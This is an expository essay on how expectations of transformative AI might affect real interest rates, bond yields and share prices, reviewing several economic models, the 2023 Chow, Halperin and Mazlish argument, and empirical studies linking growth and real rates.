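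There is evidence for both main premises. Andrews and Farboodi cite work by Annette Vissing-Jørgensen and Fatih Guvenen for the point that different people may price safe and risky assets. They also cite Daron Acemoglu and Pascual Restrepo, who showed that automation can reduce labour's share of income and increase inequality during a transition. But a lower labour share doesn't necessarily make workers poorer. If total consumption doubles and the workers' share of it falls from 60% to 40%, they consume a third more than before. In the two-group example, their consumption drops only if their share falls below 30%.

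It is also less clear that workers would stay out of the share market. Shares in the example earn 15.4% a year and bonds lose 1.2%, so anyone who could buy shares would. Once workers own enough shares to gain from the boom, they no longer want to save for a poorer future. The fall in rates therefore depends on something keeping bond buyers from owning much of what AI will make valuable.

### Competing to control AI labour

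In Maresca's 2025 model, AI also takes over people's work, but the interest rate rises. All households start out alike, and all of them can own productive capital as well as lend. AI then replaces all human labour. The economy's total labour stays the same, but the wages go to whoever controls the AI.

Each household's share of the AI labour depends on how much capital it owns at that moment. The share is proportional to

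(k/K)^λ

where k is the household's capital, K is the average household's capital, and λ measures how much wealth matters. If λ is 0, every household controls the same amount of AI labour, as though each worker received one machine to do the job instead. If λ is 1, the baseline, a household with 10% more capital than the average controls 10% more AI labour. With λ at 2 it controls 21% more, and with λ at 4, 46% more. Maresca does not specify whether the rich would gain control through markets or through politics.

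Control of AI labour would be worth a lot, because labour earns 64% of all income in the model. Capital earns a return in production and also gives its owner a claim on AI labour if AI arrives, whereas a loan pays only interest. Suppose capital earns 2% a year in production, and there is a 1% chance each year that AI will arrive and each unit of capital will bring control of AI labour worth ten units. Ignoring any change in marginal utility, that chance is worth about 0.1 units a year for each unit of capital. The expected return on capital would then be about 12% a year, so nobody would lend for less.

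This explains how saving and the interest rate can both rise. Households build up capital to get ahead of each other, which lowers the return that capital earns in production. The interest rate stays high because a lender gives up the chance to control AI labour. In the baseline, the one-year rate is 10% to 16%, compared with about 3% if λ is 0. The rate rises with λ, but by smaller and smaller amounts.

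The competition leaves everyone worse off. If all households increase their capital by 10%, each still has the average amount and so controls the same share of AI labour as before. They have consumed less for years without increasing their share. Maresca compares this to a prisoner's dilemma, in which each person's best choice leads to a result that is worse for all.

The interest rate is high because the formula counts a household's capital but not its bonds. If bonds were just as useful for gaining control of AI, a lender would give up nothing by lending, and the interest rate would equal capital's return in production. The extra saving would then push the rate down. So the model applies better if AI wealth goes to people who own particular assets, such as companies or data centres, than if any form of wealth would help people gain control of AI, for instance because they could sell their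 bonds and buy AI systems later.

The 2025 model's assumption that all households are alike also matters, because it means everyone can respond to the threat of automation by buying capital. In the 2026 model, the bond buyers respond by buying bonds, because the gains on risky assets go to other people.

### Rich households that save most of their gains

Interest rates could fall even if AI makes workers richer. Caballero (2026), in *Speculative Growth and the AI "Bubble"*, argues that AI shifts income towards owners of capital, who save a large part of it. His model assumes that the saving rate rises with wealth. In the standard theory, rich and poor households with the same prospects save the same fraction of their income, so total saving doesn't depend on which of them receives an extra dollar. Andrews and Farboodi consider Caballero's assumption well supported and cite, among others,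 a 2004 study by Dynan, Skinner and Zeldes on whether the rich save more.

Suppose an economy's income is 100. Workers earn 70 and save 5% of it, while owners earn 30 and save 40%. Total saving is 15.5. AI then raises total income to 120, of which workers earn 75 and owners 45. If the richer owners now save 45% of their income, total saving rises to 24. Both groups earn and consume more, but saving has grown by more than half while income has grown by a fifth. Unless firms want to invest that much more, the interest rate has to fall until they do.

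In Caballero's account, the real interest rate rises before it falls. Optimism about AI first raises the value of AI companies and makes it profitable to install more capital. Owners have to postpone consumption to free up goods for this investment, and they do so only if the interest rate rises. Once the capital is in place, the owners' higher income and saving bring the rate down, and the economy can settle with more capital, higher wages and a lower real rate than before.

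This outcome is not guaranteed. If investors lose their optimism too early, the economy returns to its old state, but if they lose it later, share prices fall while the installed capital remains. In the original version of the paper, Caballero also explains why so much investment can be worthwhile. AI capital does the work of labour, so the return on capital falls more slowly than usual as capital grows.

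Because the rate first rises and then falls, the effect on a yield depends on the bond's maturity. Suppose the normal real rate is 2%, and investors expect a rate of 4% for the next ten years and 1% for the twenty years after that. The 10-year yield rises to 4%, but the 30-year yield stays at 2%, so someone looking only at the 30-year bond would think investors expected nothing unusual.

Caballero's argument and the consumption-smoothing argument make different assumptions about what rich people want. In the Ramsey rule, people save only to consume later. Someone who also values wealth for its own sake, or for the power and security it brings, may keep saving however rich they expect to be. If most of AI's gains go to such people, the prospect of a boom gives them less reason to spend early than the Ramsey rule implies.

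### AI shares as insurance against AI

Workers who fear for their jobs could try to protect themselves by buying shares in AI companies. Chen (2026), in *Hedging the Singularity*, studies how much they would pay for this protection. The paper's "singularity" is a sudden jump in AI productivity that reduces the typical investor's income. In the main calculation, total consumption rises by 50% but this investor's share of it halves, so the investor consumes 25% less.

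The household can buy listed AI shares, whose dividends more than triple when the singularity comes, but not founders' stakes or shares in firms that have not yet gone public or do not yet exist. Chen's model therefore suggests why people who already own shares might still lose from AI, since much of the gain could go to assets they cannot buy.

If the singularity has a 1% chance of happening each year and carries no risk of extinction, AI shares cost 26.5 times their yearly dividends and other shares cost 13.3 times theirs. At a 0.5% yearly chance, the ratios are 15.5 and 11.1. A risk of extinction makes AI shares less valuable as insurance, because nobody would be alive to benefit from the payout. If the singularity had a 20% chance of killing everyone, the ratios at a 1% yearly chance would be 20.5 and 12.0.

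Chen's tables cover only stocks, but the model's assumptions also imply a safe interest rate. With no chance of a singularity, the one-year rate is 12.8%, which is unrealistically high because the model combines ordinary growth with a σ of only 0.25 and rather impatient households. The change in the rate is more informative than its level. A 1% yearly chance of the singularity lowers the rate to 10.4%. If the household kept its full share of total consumption, the same chance would raise the rate from 12.8% to 13.7%.

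Expected government policy can also determine whether AI raises or lowers the safe rate. Chen considers a larger singularity, in which total consumption grows tenfold but the household's consumption halves. With a 0.5% yearly chance of this event and a 5% risk that it kills everyone, these assumptions imply a safe rate of 5.3%. If the household instead expects the government to tax away 30% of what the AI owners consume and give it to the household, it expects to consume 3.5 times as much as before the singularity, even with about a quarter of the money wasted. It then has little reason to save for that event, and the safe rate is 13.3%, above the level without AI.

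The model assumes the household's loss rather than deriving it. The household's share of consumption halves no matter how much AI stock it owns, because the loss represents income, such as wages, that no listed stock can replace. If people could buy enough AI stock to make up for their lost wages, both the high stock prices and the fall in the safe rate would largely disappear.

AI agents running on Anthropic's Claude wrote most of the paper. Chen, an economist at the Federal Reserve Board, supplied a short outline and a set of tests, chose the best of five drafts, and corrected a few errors by hand. Chen writes in the preface that the agents made minor mathematical mistakes and that a proposition about households blocking AI development is incorrect as stated. That error does not affect the prices above, and the ratios for shares outside AI follow from the paper's formula.

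### Borrowing against an AI fortune

In the two-group example the rate fell to −1.2% because the owners could not borrow. Yet they have every reason to. They expect to consume almost four times as much in ten years, and the workers would be glad to lend to them. The interest rate depends on how much of this lending takes place:

| Lending by workers this year | Yearly real interest rate |
|---|---|
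| 0 | −1.2% |
| 5 | 0.7% |
| 10 | 3.1% |
| 15 | 6.4% |
| 17.1 | 8.3% |

When the workers lend 17.1 units, neither group wants to trade further. The workers consume 42.9 units this year and 85.8 in ten years, and the owners consume 57.1 and then 114.2. Both groups' consumption doubles, and the interest rate is 8.3%, the same as in a model with a representative agent. The workers' income still falls by a fifth, but the interest on their loans more than makes up for it. Automation that cuts workers' income is therefore not enough to lower the real interest rate.

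In practice, owners may find it hard to borrow this much. Most of their future wealth exists only if the boom happens, and a lender who wants a safe asset needs to be repaid even if it doesn't. A founder can offer shares as security, but a careful bank lends only part of their current value. Workers who are afraid of losing their jobs may not want to lend money if repayment depends on the success of AI.

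Companies can borrow on their shareholders' behalf, as when a technology company sells bonds to savers to pay for data centres. The interest rate in the example is the same whether the borrowers consume the 10 units or build with them, because either way workers have 10 units less to consume now and expect a repayment later. But corporate bonds are less safe than government bonds, so they may not satisfy the workers' demand for safety.

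A government can also transfer part of the gains from the boom to workers by selling them bonds now and taxing the owners later to repay the debt. The workers then expect to be richer in ten years, which raises the interest rate. If it taxes the workers instead, and spends the borrowed money on them, they are no better off in ten years and the rate does not change.

In the example, the expected boom raises the rate above its normal 3% if the workers lend more than about 10 units, a quarter of what the owners consume this year, and lowers it if they lend less. Whether expected growth raises or lowers the rate therefore depends on how much of the future gains the winners can credibly promise to today's bond buyers.

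## Whether beliefs about AI reach bond prices

In the examples so far, bond prices reflect whatever beliefs buyers are assumed to hold. Real investors may never have thought about transformative AI, or they may expect it but see no way to profit from it. Either possibility would greatly weaken the argument that low rates show transformative AI is not coming soon, but neither affects the claim that rates would rise if people expected it.

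### The inference from low rates in 2023

In their original essay, Chow, Halperin and Mazlish concluded from interest rates at the end of 2022 that investors did not see a high probability of explosive growth or extinction in the next 30 to 50 years. The US 30-year real yield was then 1.6%, after averaging 0.7% over the year, and a 100-year Austrian government bond with no protection against inflation yielded less than 3%. Unless transformative AI was in fact a long way off, long-term bonds were too expensive.

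Chow and colleagues estimated that if investors were wrong, at least $1 trillion was at stake in US Treasury bonds alone. They used duration, which measures how far a bond's price falls when yields rise. Privately held Treasury bonds had an average duration of about 4 years, so a rise of one percentage point would lower their prices by about 4%. Cotra's forecasts imply a rise of about three points, which would lower the value of a $17 trillion market by 12%, or about $2 trillion. Bonds with more than ten years left to maturity would bear slightly more than half of that loss. The $1 trillion estimate counts only those bonds and is rounded down.

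The $1 trillion is what bondholders would lose, and traders could not win all of it. To do that, they would have to bet against every long Treasury bond at the old price, but their own selling would push the price down long before they finished.

Low interest rates are stronger evidence against transformative AI the more likely investors would be to see it coming. Suppose someone thinks there is a 30% chance of transformative AI within twenty years, and a 5% chance that yields would be high even if it were not coming. If there is a 90% chance that investors would foresee it and push yields up, low yields should reduce the estimate from 30% to 4%. If that chance is 50%, the estimate should fall to 18%, and if it is 10%, only to 29%.

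The inference also depends on having the right theory of interest rates. Chow and colleagues acknowledge that a test of whether prices are correct also tests the theory that defines the correct price, a problem the economist Eugene Fama described in 1970. In Maresca's 2026 model, for example, AI lowers yields slightly. In the abstract on Marginal Revolution, Maresca advises caution in treating long-term yields as a signal of what investors expect.

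### Selling bonds short

An investor who expects yields to rise can sell bonds short, which means borrowing a bond, selling it, and buying one back later to return to the lender. The investor gains if the price has fallen in the meantime.

Suppose an investor did this at the end of 2022 with an inflation-linked bond that makes a single payment of $1,000 after thirty years. At a yield of 1.6%, the bond sold for $621. If the investor kept the money in an account that also earned 1.6% after inflation, it grew to $641 in two years. The result depends on the bond's yield at that point:

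| Yield after two years | Cost of buying the bond back | Gain or loss |
|---|---|---|
| 4.6% | $284 | +$357 |
| 2.6% | $487 | +$154 |
| 1.6% | $641 | 0 |
| 0.6% | $846 | −$205 |
| −0.4% | $1,119 | −$478 |

In the first row, other investors have come to agree with Cotra's forecasts, and the short seller gains more than half the bond's original price. If nobody has changed their mind, the trade earns nothing. In the last row, yields have returned to their level at the start of 2022, and the short seller loses money. A loss of that size could force an investor to close the trade even if the forecast about AI later proved correct, a risk that Chow and colleagues warn about.

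Their essay gives larger gains. It calculates that if yields rose three points, a fund of long inflation-linked bonds would lose 60% of its value, and a fund making a triple-sized bet against long bonds would gain 162%. These figures assume that the price falls by the same amount with each further rise in yields, but the falls get smaller. A single-payment bond with twenty years left would lose about 44% from the same three-point rise.

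Short sellers can also lose money by waiting, because cash usually earns less than long bonds. If cash earned one percentage point less than the bond in the example, a short seller who waited ten years while yields stayed the same would lose $69. In the Future of Life Institute interview, Halperin accepted that markets are worse at correcting errors when bets against them take a long time to pay off. He gave the example of election betting, where hopeless candidates can keep implausibly good odds for years because betting against them ties up money.

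The trade makes money when yields rise, whether or not AI is the cause. An investor who held the short position until the end of March 2026, when the 30-year yield was 2.75%, would have gained about $170.

Some people who expect transformative AI have bet on higher interest rates. The AI safety researcher Paul Christiano wrote that he had sold 30-year government bonds short. Leopold Aschenbrenner, who founded an investment fund based on his forecasts of rapid AI progress, has said he expects rates to rise as bond traders begin to take that progress into account. By September 2025 his fund reportedly managed $1.5 billion, less than 0.01% of the Treasury market by the essay's calculation.

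### A payoff that comes too late

The main objection to the second claim came from readers on the Effective Altruism Forum, where the essay first appeared. If a ticket paid $100 on the day after transformative AI arrived, its owner would by then be dead, or so rich that $100 hardly mattered. Nobody would want to own the ticket on the last day, so nobody would buy it the day before to resell it, and so on back to the present. A short position in bonds is like this ticket if yields do not rise until AI arrives.

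On this view, someone who foresees transformative AI has no reason to bet on it and just spends more. But one person's spending cannot move the interest rate. The world saves roughly $30 trillion a year, so ten million people would each have to spend an extra $30,000 to reduce saving by 1%. The real yield would then reflect what millions of ordinary savers believe, and the best-informed investors would have little influence on it.

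Chow and colleagues reply that yields only have to rise some time before AI arrives. In the first row of the table, the short seller collects $357 after two years and may have many years left to spend it. The essay argues that the trade fails only if AI kills everyone almost overnight and investors see no danger until then. In the 2025 model, Maresca also finds that beliefs about AI can push rates up well before any breakthrough. But all households in that model share the same beliefs, so it cannot show how a forecast would spread from a few investors to everyone else.

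Chow, Halperin and Mazlish also argued online that the objection would apply to any trade based on special knowledge, because all such trades rely on the price eventually moving to the correct level. Most of these trades, however, do not require anyone else to be persuaded in advance. A trader who foresees a company's losses gets paid when the company publishes its accounts. Extinction would prove the trader right but leave nobody to collect the money, so the trader can profit only if other people become convinced beforehand.

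An economic boom is different, because the short sale can pay off while money is still useful. In the essay's model, growth jumps to 30% a year, but incomes start from their ordinary level. If the boom began ten years after the short sale, yields would rise to about 31%, and the bond, with twenty years left, would be worth about $4.50. The investor's cash would have grown to $728, for a gain of about $723. Yet the investor would be no richer than other people had been the year before, and incomes would take more than two and a half years to double. Traders who foresaw this gain would sell bonds earlier, so yields would rise sooner.

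The objection is therefore strong for a sudden extinction or a boom that makes everyone rich within weeks, but much weaker for a boom that takes years.

### Borrowing instead of betting

An investor could avoid the problem by borrowing money for thirty years and spending it now. The benefit comes at once, so it does not depend on whether other investors change their minds. Chow and colleagues suggest that philanthropists who expect transformative AI soon could borrow this way to pay for AI safety research.

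Few lenders, though, will make an unsecured loan that the borrower can spend freely and repay after twenty years. A mortgage comes closest, but it requires a house, and a student loan requires enrollment in a course.

People who own long-term bonds can sell them to spend more now, without having to borrow. But pension funds hold many of these bonds to pay pensions decades from now. A fund manager who believed the world would end by 2045 could not spend the fund's money, and selling the bonds for that reason might break the fund's rules. Hedge funds can trade freely, but they usually hold bonds because they expect the price to change within months.

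People who act on their beliefs about AI do not all change their saving in the same direction. Halperin said in the Future of Life Institute interview that his colleague Anton Korinek, an economist who studies AI, has talked about putting less into his children's college savings. People in San Francisco told Halperin that they wanted to save more because they were so unsure what was coming.

### Households that do not look ahead

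Most households probably think little about how AI will affect the economy in thirty years. Chow and colleagues argue in the November 2023 version of their paper that interest rates can still reflect expectations about the future as long as financial markets are forward-looking. They cite a model by Dupraz, Le Bihan and Matheron that combines short-sighted consumers with forward-looking markets.

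Suppose households will notice a boom only after it starts, but traders foresee it and expect the one-year real rate to be 2% for twenty years and then 10% for ten years. Anyone saving for thirty years could lend for one year at a time and earn about 4.6% a year on average. Nobody would buy a 30-year bond that yielded only 2%, so its yield would rise today, even though no household had changed how much it saves.

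Traders who foresee transformative AI will push up long-term yields today only if short-term rates eventually rise. In a boom, they would rise once households noticed that their incomes were growing or firms began to compete for capital. But if short-sighted households kept saving as usual until a sudden extinction, short-term rates would never rise. The 30-year yield might then stay at 2% even if traders foresaw the extinction perfectly, because they would have no higher short-term rates to anticipate.

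### Secrecy and what investors expect

Investors also cannot react to what they don't know. Halperin agreed in the interview that prices would not reflect an AI that ten people secretly built in a basement. He thought such secrecy unlikely, partly because information leaks. He cited research by Suresh Naidu and co-authors, which found that shares in companies that stood to benefit from CIA-backed coups rose before the coups. The interviewer pointed out that large data centres are hard to hide, but that companies might more easily conceal AI systems that do AI research.

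Another of Halperin's examples dates from 1954, when the economist Armen Alchian worked out from share prices that lithium was an ingredient of the hydrogen bomb. According to the essay, shares in lithium producers rose by 461%, while shares in producers of other candidate metals hardly moved. Both examples involve companies that obviously stood to gain from the secret. Employees of an AI company who learned of a breakthrough would probably buy shares in the company's suppliers, and few would think of betting against government bonds.

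Surveys suggest that most economists and financial forecasters have not expected explosive growth. In a 2023 Centre for Macroeconomics survey of European economists, reported in the November 2023 paper, 64% chose the answer that AI would raise world growth to between 4% and 6% a year over the next decade, though many of them commented that they expected less. Another 36% expected no change. In a survey by Korinek and co-authors, the median AI researcher expected human-level machine intelligence before 2050 and the median economist after 2070. In September 2025 Halperin said that the average ten-year growth forecast of investment banks and consultancies had hardly changed, although a few forecasters were much more optimistic.

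Low yields are therefore consistent with what most economists and forecasters say they believe. But the belief reflected in a price can differ from a survey average. As Halperin explained, a price reflects the view of the marginal trader, who is indifferent between buying and selling. That trader may know more than the average survey respondent, because people with strong views and good information tend to bet more.

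Several commenters doubted that the marginal bond trader had any view on transformative AI. One argued that a price can reflect only the thinking traders have done, and that a search of trading firms' internal messages would find nothing about AI and interest rates. Others replied that with so much money at stake, somebody would have looked into it. Halperin said in 2025 that very few people in finance had been thinking about transformative AI two or three years earlier. He nevertheless thought interest rates had been an especially useful guide then, because so few other people were studying the question. But if bond traders weren't studying it either, the low yields of 2022 contained little information about AI.

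The commenters also disagreed about whether markets had been slow to react to COVID-19. US share prices started to fall sharply on 20 February 2020, weeks after some forum members had begun stocking up on supplies. One commenter first thought this was late but changed his mind after checking the case counts. 21 February was the first day on which at least three countries besides China each reported ten or more new cases. Even if investors reacted at the right time, they were responding to an event that had already begun, which is weak evidence about whether they can foresee one that is decades away.

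Halperin relies only partly on market prices, and told the Future of Life Institute that he is considerably more optimistic about AI than investors are.

### Share prices as a gauge

Share prices do react to ideas about AI. In February 2026, US shares fell after Citrini published an essay, written as if from June 2028, that described AI replacing office workers on a huge scale. Halperin said in the Mercatus Center interview that the episode showed how far ahead investors look, although the timing alone does not prove that the essay caused the fall.

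Expectations of transformative AI are harder to infer from share prices than from bond yields. In an appendix to the 2023 essay, Chow, Halperin and Mazlish give several reasons, the most important being that extinction would make shares worthless. Suppose there is a 10% chance that AI kills everyone, a 10% chance that it doubles the value of shares, and an 80% chance that it does neither. A share worth $100 without AI would still be worth $100, because the possible gain and loss cancel. Both possibilities raise bond yields, however. In the earlier 30-year example, a 10% chance of extinction and a 10% chance of the boom would together raise the yield by 0.7 percentage points.

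Even if AI goes well, shareholders may not receive the profits. A government might nationalise a company that developed transformative AI, and OpenAI had promised to limit its investors' profits, though by September 2025 it was moving away from that limit. The company that succeeds might also not be publicly traded. Microsoft is, but its shares rose by only about 1%, well within a normal day's movement, when it announced a large investment in OpenAI in January 2023.

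Higher interest rates can also outweigh higher profits, as they do when the elasticity of intertemporal substitution (σ) is below 1. Suppose that in ten years AI will double both people's consumption and the dividend on a typical share. The price investors would pay today for that dividend changes as follows:

| σ | Fall in the value of a future dollar | Change in the price of the dividend |
|---|---|---|
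| 2 | 29% | +41% |
| 1 | 50% | 0 |
| 0.5 | 75% | −50% |

Chow and colleagues accidentally reverse the condition on σ in both the appendix and the November 2023 paper, writing that growth lowers share prices if σ is above 1.

A commenter on the appendix suggested comparing the share prices of chip makers with those of other companies. Higher interest rates and the risk of extinction lower both, so much of their effect cancels out. Investors who bet on chip makers have also earned far more than those who bet against bonds. Between January 2023 and September 2025, Nvidia's share price rose by roughly 1,000%, while the 30-year real yield rose by about one percentage point. But a high price for Nvidia relative to other companies shows only that investors expect it to earn a great deal from selling chips, which it could do whether the world economy grows by 4% or 30% a year.

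## What data on growth and real rates show

The link between expected growth and real interest rates should also appear in ordinary times, when no one expects explosive growth. Countries whose people expect faster growth should have higher real rates, and a country's real rate should rise when its growth prospects improve. Most economists who looked found this pattern to be weak, absent or reversed. Chow and colleagues did find it, using inflation-linked bonds and professional forecasts, but expected growth explains only a small part of the movement in real rates.

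### Studies that found little or no link

Lunsford and West (2018), in *Some Evidence on Secular Drivers of U.S. Safe Real Rates*, compared the American real rate with more than thirty variables, in most cases from 1890 to 2016. They based the real rate on interest rates for very short loans, which since 1934 have been three-month Treasury bills. To remove the effects of booms and recessions, they averaged each variable over ten years or filtered out its faster movements. They checked whether decades of fast growth were also decades of high real rates.

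In Lunsford and West's 127 years of data, growth in GDP per person had almost no relation to the real rate, although the two moved together after 1950. Faster growth in productivity, meaning output from a given amount of labour and capital, went with lower real rates. All six of their estimates for productivity were negative, and most were statistically significant, though they used lenient 68% confidence intervals because the data contain only twelve separate decades.

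The productivity result is a problem for the AI argument, because AI would speed up growth mainly by raising productivity. The pattern appears in unusual periods such as the Second World War, when real rates were low and productivity grew fast, but also between the mid-1980s and the mid-2000s, when productivity growth rose while real rates fell. Faster growth in total hours worked, by contrast, went with higher real rates throughout.

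Evidence from other countries is similar. In *Why so low for so long?*, Borio, Disyatat and colleagues (2019) studied 19 countries from 1870 onwards. They looked for links between real rates and the forces that drive saving and investment, which include output growth and productivity growth in the paper's 2017 version. They found some of the expected links, particularly in the last thirty years, but these did not hold over the full period. Lasting shifts in real rates coincided instead with changes in monetary regime, the rules that central banks follow, such as the gold standard or inflation targeting.

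Andrews and Farboodi count two other well-known studies among those that found a modest or negative link between growth and real rates. In 2016 James Hamilton and co-authors studied the US central bank's short-term interest rate and found that it was related to growth in some periods but not in others. In 2024 Kenneth Rogoff, Barbara Rossi and Paul Schmelzing studied long-term real rates from 1311 to 2022.

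### Estimating expected inflation and default risk

Inflation-linked bonds are too recent for studies that cover such long periods. For most of history nobody recorded how much inflation lenders expected, so economists have to estimate it.

Lunsford and West set expected inflation to zero for the years up to 1914. For each later year, they estimated it from past inflation, using the previous twenty years of data to measure how much of one year's inflation carries over to the next. For example, if inflation has averaged 2% and 80% of any deviation from that average carries over, the method gives expected inflation of 10% after a year of 12% inflation. A Treasury bill that pays 1% then has an estimated real rate of −9%. But if lenders knew that the inflation came from a war and expected only 3% in the coming year, the real rate they expected was −2%. Lunsford and West's estimated real rate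 has its deepest troughs in 1917 and 1946, when their measure of expected inflation jumped.

Random errors of this kind would hide a link between growth and real rates but would not reverse it. Wartime errors may not be random, however. A large war can raise both inflation and output, so the method may understate the real rate when the economy is growing fast. That could produce a spurious negative link in the 1940s, but it can't explain the negative link between real rates and productivity after the mid-1980s, when inflation was fairly stable.

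Default risk distorts the older data further. If a king borrows at 8% and there is a 5% chance each year that he repays nothing, the lender can expect to earn only about 2.6%. Chow and colleagues suspect that this affects Schmelzing's earlier estimates, in which real rates rise sharply during the Napoleonic Wars. Lenders then probably charged more because a government might lose the war and fail to pay.

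### Short and long horizons

Over a year or two, central banks can reverse the link between growth and real rates. Suppose consumption was 99 last year and would normally be 100 this year and 101 next year. If the central bank raises the real rate by three percentage points for a year, households cut their spending to 97 this year, and it recovers to 101 next year. Consumption therefore falls from last year to this year, while the real rate is high.

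The Euler equation still holds in this example with an elasticity of intertemporal substitution of 1. Consumption grows by about 4% after the cut instead of 1%, which matches the higher rate. But comparing this year with last year shows a high real rate and a 2% fall in consumption.

Ten-year yields largely avoid this problem. If interest rates are three percentage points higher for one year, a ten-year yield rises by only 0.3 points, and consumption ten years from now is unchanged. Lunsford and West's ten-year averages also reduce the problem, so using short-term rates does not by itself explain their results.

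Lunsford and West compare the average interest rate over a decade with growth in the same decade. The theory, however, relates the rate at the start of a decade to the growth that people expect at that time. Someone who lent money in early 1929 probably did not expect the Great Depression, so the growth that followed is a poor measure of what that lender expected.

Monetary policy can also affect real rates for longer than a decade. Lunsford and West suggest that US policies that held down government borrowing costs still influenced rates after 1951. Recent long-term yields may reflect monetary policy too. In the Mercatus Center interview, Halperin said that long-term rates had risen by roughly 3.5 percentage points since the depths of the pandemic, probably because of monetary policy and the fight against inflation.

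### Inflation-linked bonds and professional forecasts

Chow and colleagues designed their tests to avoid most of these problems. They compare ten-year real rates with professional forecasts of growth over the next ten years, so both the horizon and the timing fit the theory. Consensus Economics, a firm that polls forecasters in 89 countries, collected these forecasts twice a year before 2014 and has collected them quarterly since.

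They measure the real rate in two ways. The first is the yield on inflation-linked bonds, which 14 countries in their data have issued, including Britain, Japan, Brazil and South Africa. The second, which covers many more countries, is the yield on an ordinary ten-year bond minus the inflation that forecasters expect over the same ten years.

To remove default risk, Chow and colleagues use the prices of credit default swaps, contracts that insure bondholders against default. They have these prices for 62 countries and assume that bondholders recover 60% of their money after a default. If the insurance costs 1% a year, their formula gives a 22% chance of default within ten years, or about 2.5% a year. They subtract this yearly probability from the yield.

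This adjustment seems too large. A bondholder who recovers 60% after a default loses only 40%, so the expected loss is about 1% a year, which is the price of the insurance. If default becomes less likely when a country's growth prospects improve, subtracting too much would exaggerate the link between growth and real rates. Chow and colleagues also tried subtracting only the price of the insurance and report that the link remained positive and statistically significant.

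The main results, from the November 2023 draft, are about changes within each country. The table shows how many percentage points the real rate rose, on average, for each extra percentage point of expected growth.

| Period of change | Linked bonds, GDP | Linked bonds, consumption | Ordinary bonds, GDP | Ordinary bonds, consumption | Share of variation explained |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One survey to the next | 0.99 | 0.50 | 0.42 | 0.23 | 1–6% |
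| Two years | 0.41 | 0.44 | 0.33 | 0.28 | 1–5% |
| Five years | 0.40 | 0.63 | 0.89 | 0.82 | 3–10% |

All twelve estimates are positive, and eleven are significant at the 5% level. Their average is the 0.53 given earlier. Comparing levels instead of changes gives about 0.6 for inflation-linked bonds and 0.2 for ordinary bonds. Chow and colleagues trust the changes more, because subtracting one date's rate from another's removes any constant error in a country's measured real rate.

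Andrews and Farboodi say the June 2026 version reaches the same broad conclusion. They summarize it as finding that medium-term real rates are positively correlated with both expected and actual growth across countries.

### What the weak fit means

Growth forecasts explain at most a tenth of the changes in real rates. Some of the rest is probably measurement error, but much of it must come from other forces. Equitable Growth's *Must-Read Pre-Liftoff Lollapalooza* quotes Łukasz Rachel and Thomas Smith, who tried to list those forces. Long-term real rates around the world had fallen by about 4.5 percentage points over thirty years, and they thought they could account for about 4 of those points. Slower growth was one cause, but ageing, inequality, cheaper capital goods and other changes in saving and investment appeared to matter more. With a slope of 0.5, expected growth would have had to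 drop by nine points, more than the world's entire growth rate, to explain the whole fall.

The weak fit matters most when inferring expectations from yields. In the five-year data for inflation-linked bonds, a one-point rise in expected consumption growth goes with a 0.63-point rise in the real rate, but a one-point rise in the real rate goes with a rise of only about 0.16 points in expected growth. (The two slopes multiply to 0.10, the share of variation explained.) A rise in yields is therefore weak evidence that forecasters have become more optimistic, even if greater optimism does raise yields.

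Chow and colleagues accept that many other forces affect real rates, but argue that growth on the scale of transformative AI would outweigh them. This is convincing if investors are nearly certain of a boom, because the predicted rise is then far larger than 4.5 points. It is much less convincing if investors give the boom a 10% chance, which would add only about a third of a point to a 30-year yield.

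### Overlapping decades and ageing populations

In a separate test, Chow and colleagues compare real yields with subsequent growth in the United States, Britain, Canada and Australia. Higher yields went with faster growth over the next ten years, and over the next fifteen and twenty where they had the data. They then apply the ten-year relationship to yields at the end of 2022. A real yield of 1.6% in the United States implies growth of 2.6% a year over the next decade, and −0.2% in Britain implies 0.7%. They add that this takes the results "far too seriously".

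The scatter plots contain fewer independent observations than they seem to, because the ten-year periods overlap. For example, the ten years after 2005 and the ten years after 2006 have nine years in common. The American data begin at the end of 1999, so they cover only two non-overlapping decades by the end of 2022. The other three countries bring the total to ten, and even these aren't fully independent, because growth in the four countries tends to rise and fall together.

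Ordinary bond yields also move together across countries, and *International Yield Co-movements*, by Bekaert and Ermolov, found that real rates are the main reason. The same problem affects the five-year changes in the table. The 183 observations for inflation-linked bonds overlap heavily and probably amount to a few dozen separate episodes at most. Chow and colleagues adjust their standard errors for correlation over time, but this does not fully account for shocks that hit many countries at once.

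Real yields and growth both declined in rich countries between the 1990s and the 2010s, and any two series with a downward trend will be correlated. Smoking also declined in all four countries, so it would be correlated with real yields.

Ageing is a more plausible common cause of slow growth and low real rates. When fewer young people start work, a country's total output grows more slowly. A larger share of its population is also in late middle age, when people tend to save a lot, and their saving pushes real rates down. Growth and real rates would then fall together even if slower expected growth did not itself lead anyone to save more. Lunsford and West's results fit this explanation. Real rates were lower when a larger share of Americans were aged 40 to 64, and higher when total hours worked grew faster.

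Chow and colleagues' forecasts are for a country's total GDP or consumption, not GDP or consumption per person, so they include the effect of changes in the size of the workforce. The positive link they find between growth and real rates could therefore come partly from workforce growth, the component of growth that was associated with higher rates in Lunsford and West's data.

This objection applies less to changes from one survey to the next, because population forecasts hardly move in three or six months. But short-term changes in expected growth and real yields can also have other causes. In a financial crisis, forecasters cut their growth predictions while central banks cut interest rates and frightened investors buy safe bonds. Expected growth and real yields then fall together, even though households have not changed their saving for the reason the theory gives.

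Chow and colleagues planned to use patents to isolate the effect of growth expectations on real rates. News of an important invention should make people expect more growth, and its timing has little to do with central banks or ageing. If real rates rise after such news, higher expected growth is the likely cause. The introduction to the November 2023 draft presents the patent test as part of its evidence, but the section on the test contains no results and ends with "In progress". Andrews and Farboodi mention correlations but no patent test in their summary of the June 2026 version. The published evidence that growth expectations cause higher real rates is therefore still correlational.

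### Whether the method or the period explains the disagreement

Chow and colleagues attribute the difference between their results and earlier ones largely to better measurement, but the period could also explain it. Their data cover roughly the last thirty years. Borio and colleagues also found some of the expected links in that period, even though they used the older method of estimating inflation. Lunsford and West, who also used the older method, found a positive link between real rates and GDP growth after 1950.

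A direct test would apply the older method to the same countries and years as the new one. If the link disappeared, differences in measurement would probably explain the conflicting results. If it remained, the link would probably depend on something particular to recent decades, such as freer capital markets or central banks that keep inflation stable. The AI argument could still hold in that case, because bond investors today live under those conditions, but the link could weaken again if they changed.

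### From one point of growth to thirty

If growth rose from 2% to 30%, the average slope of 0.53 would imply a rise of about 15 percentage points in the ten-year real rate. The lowest estimate in the table implies a rise of 6 points. The highest implies 28, the same as the Ramsey rule with an elasticity of 1, so most of the estimates imply a smaller effect than that rule does. Even 6 points would be more than the fall in world real rates that Rachel and Smith tried to explain.

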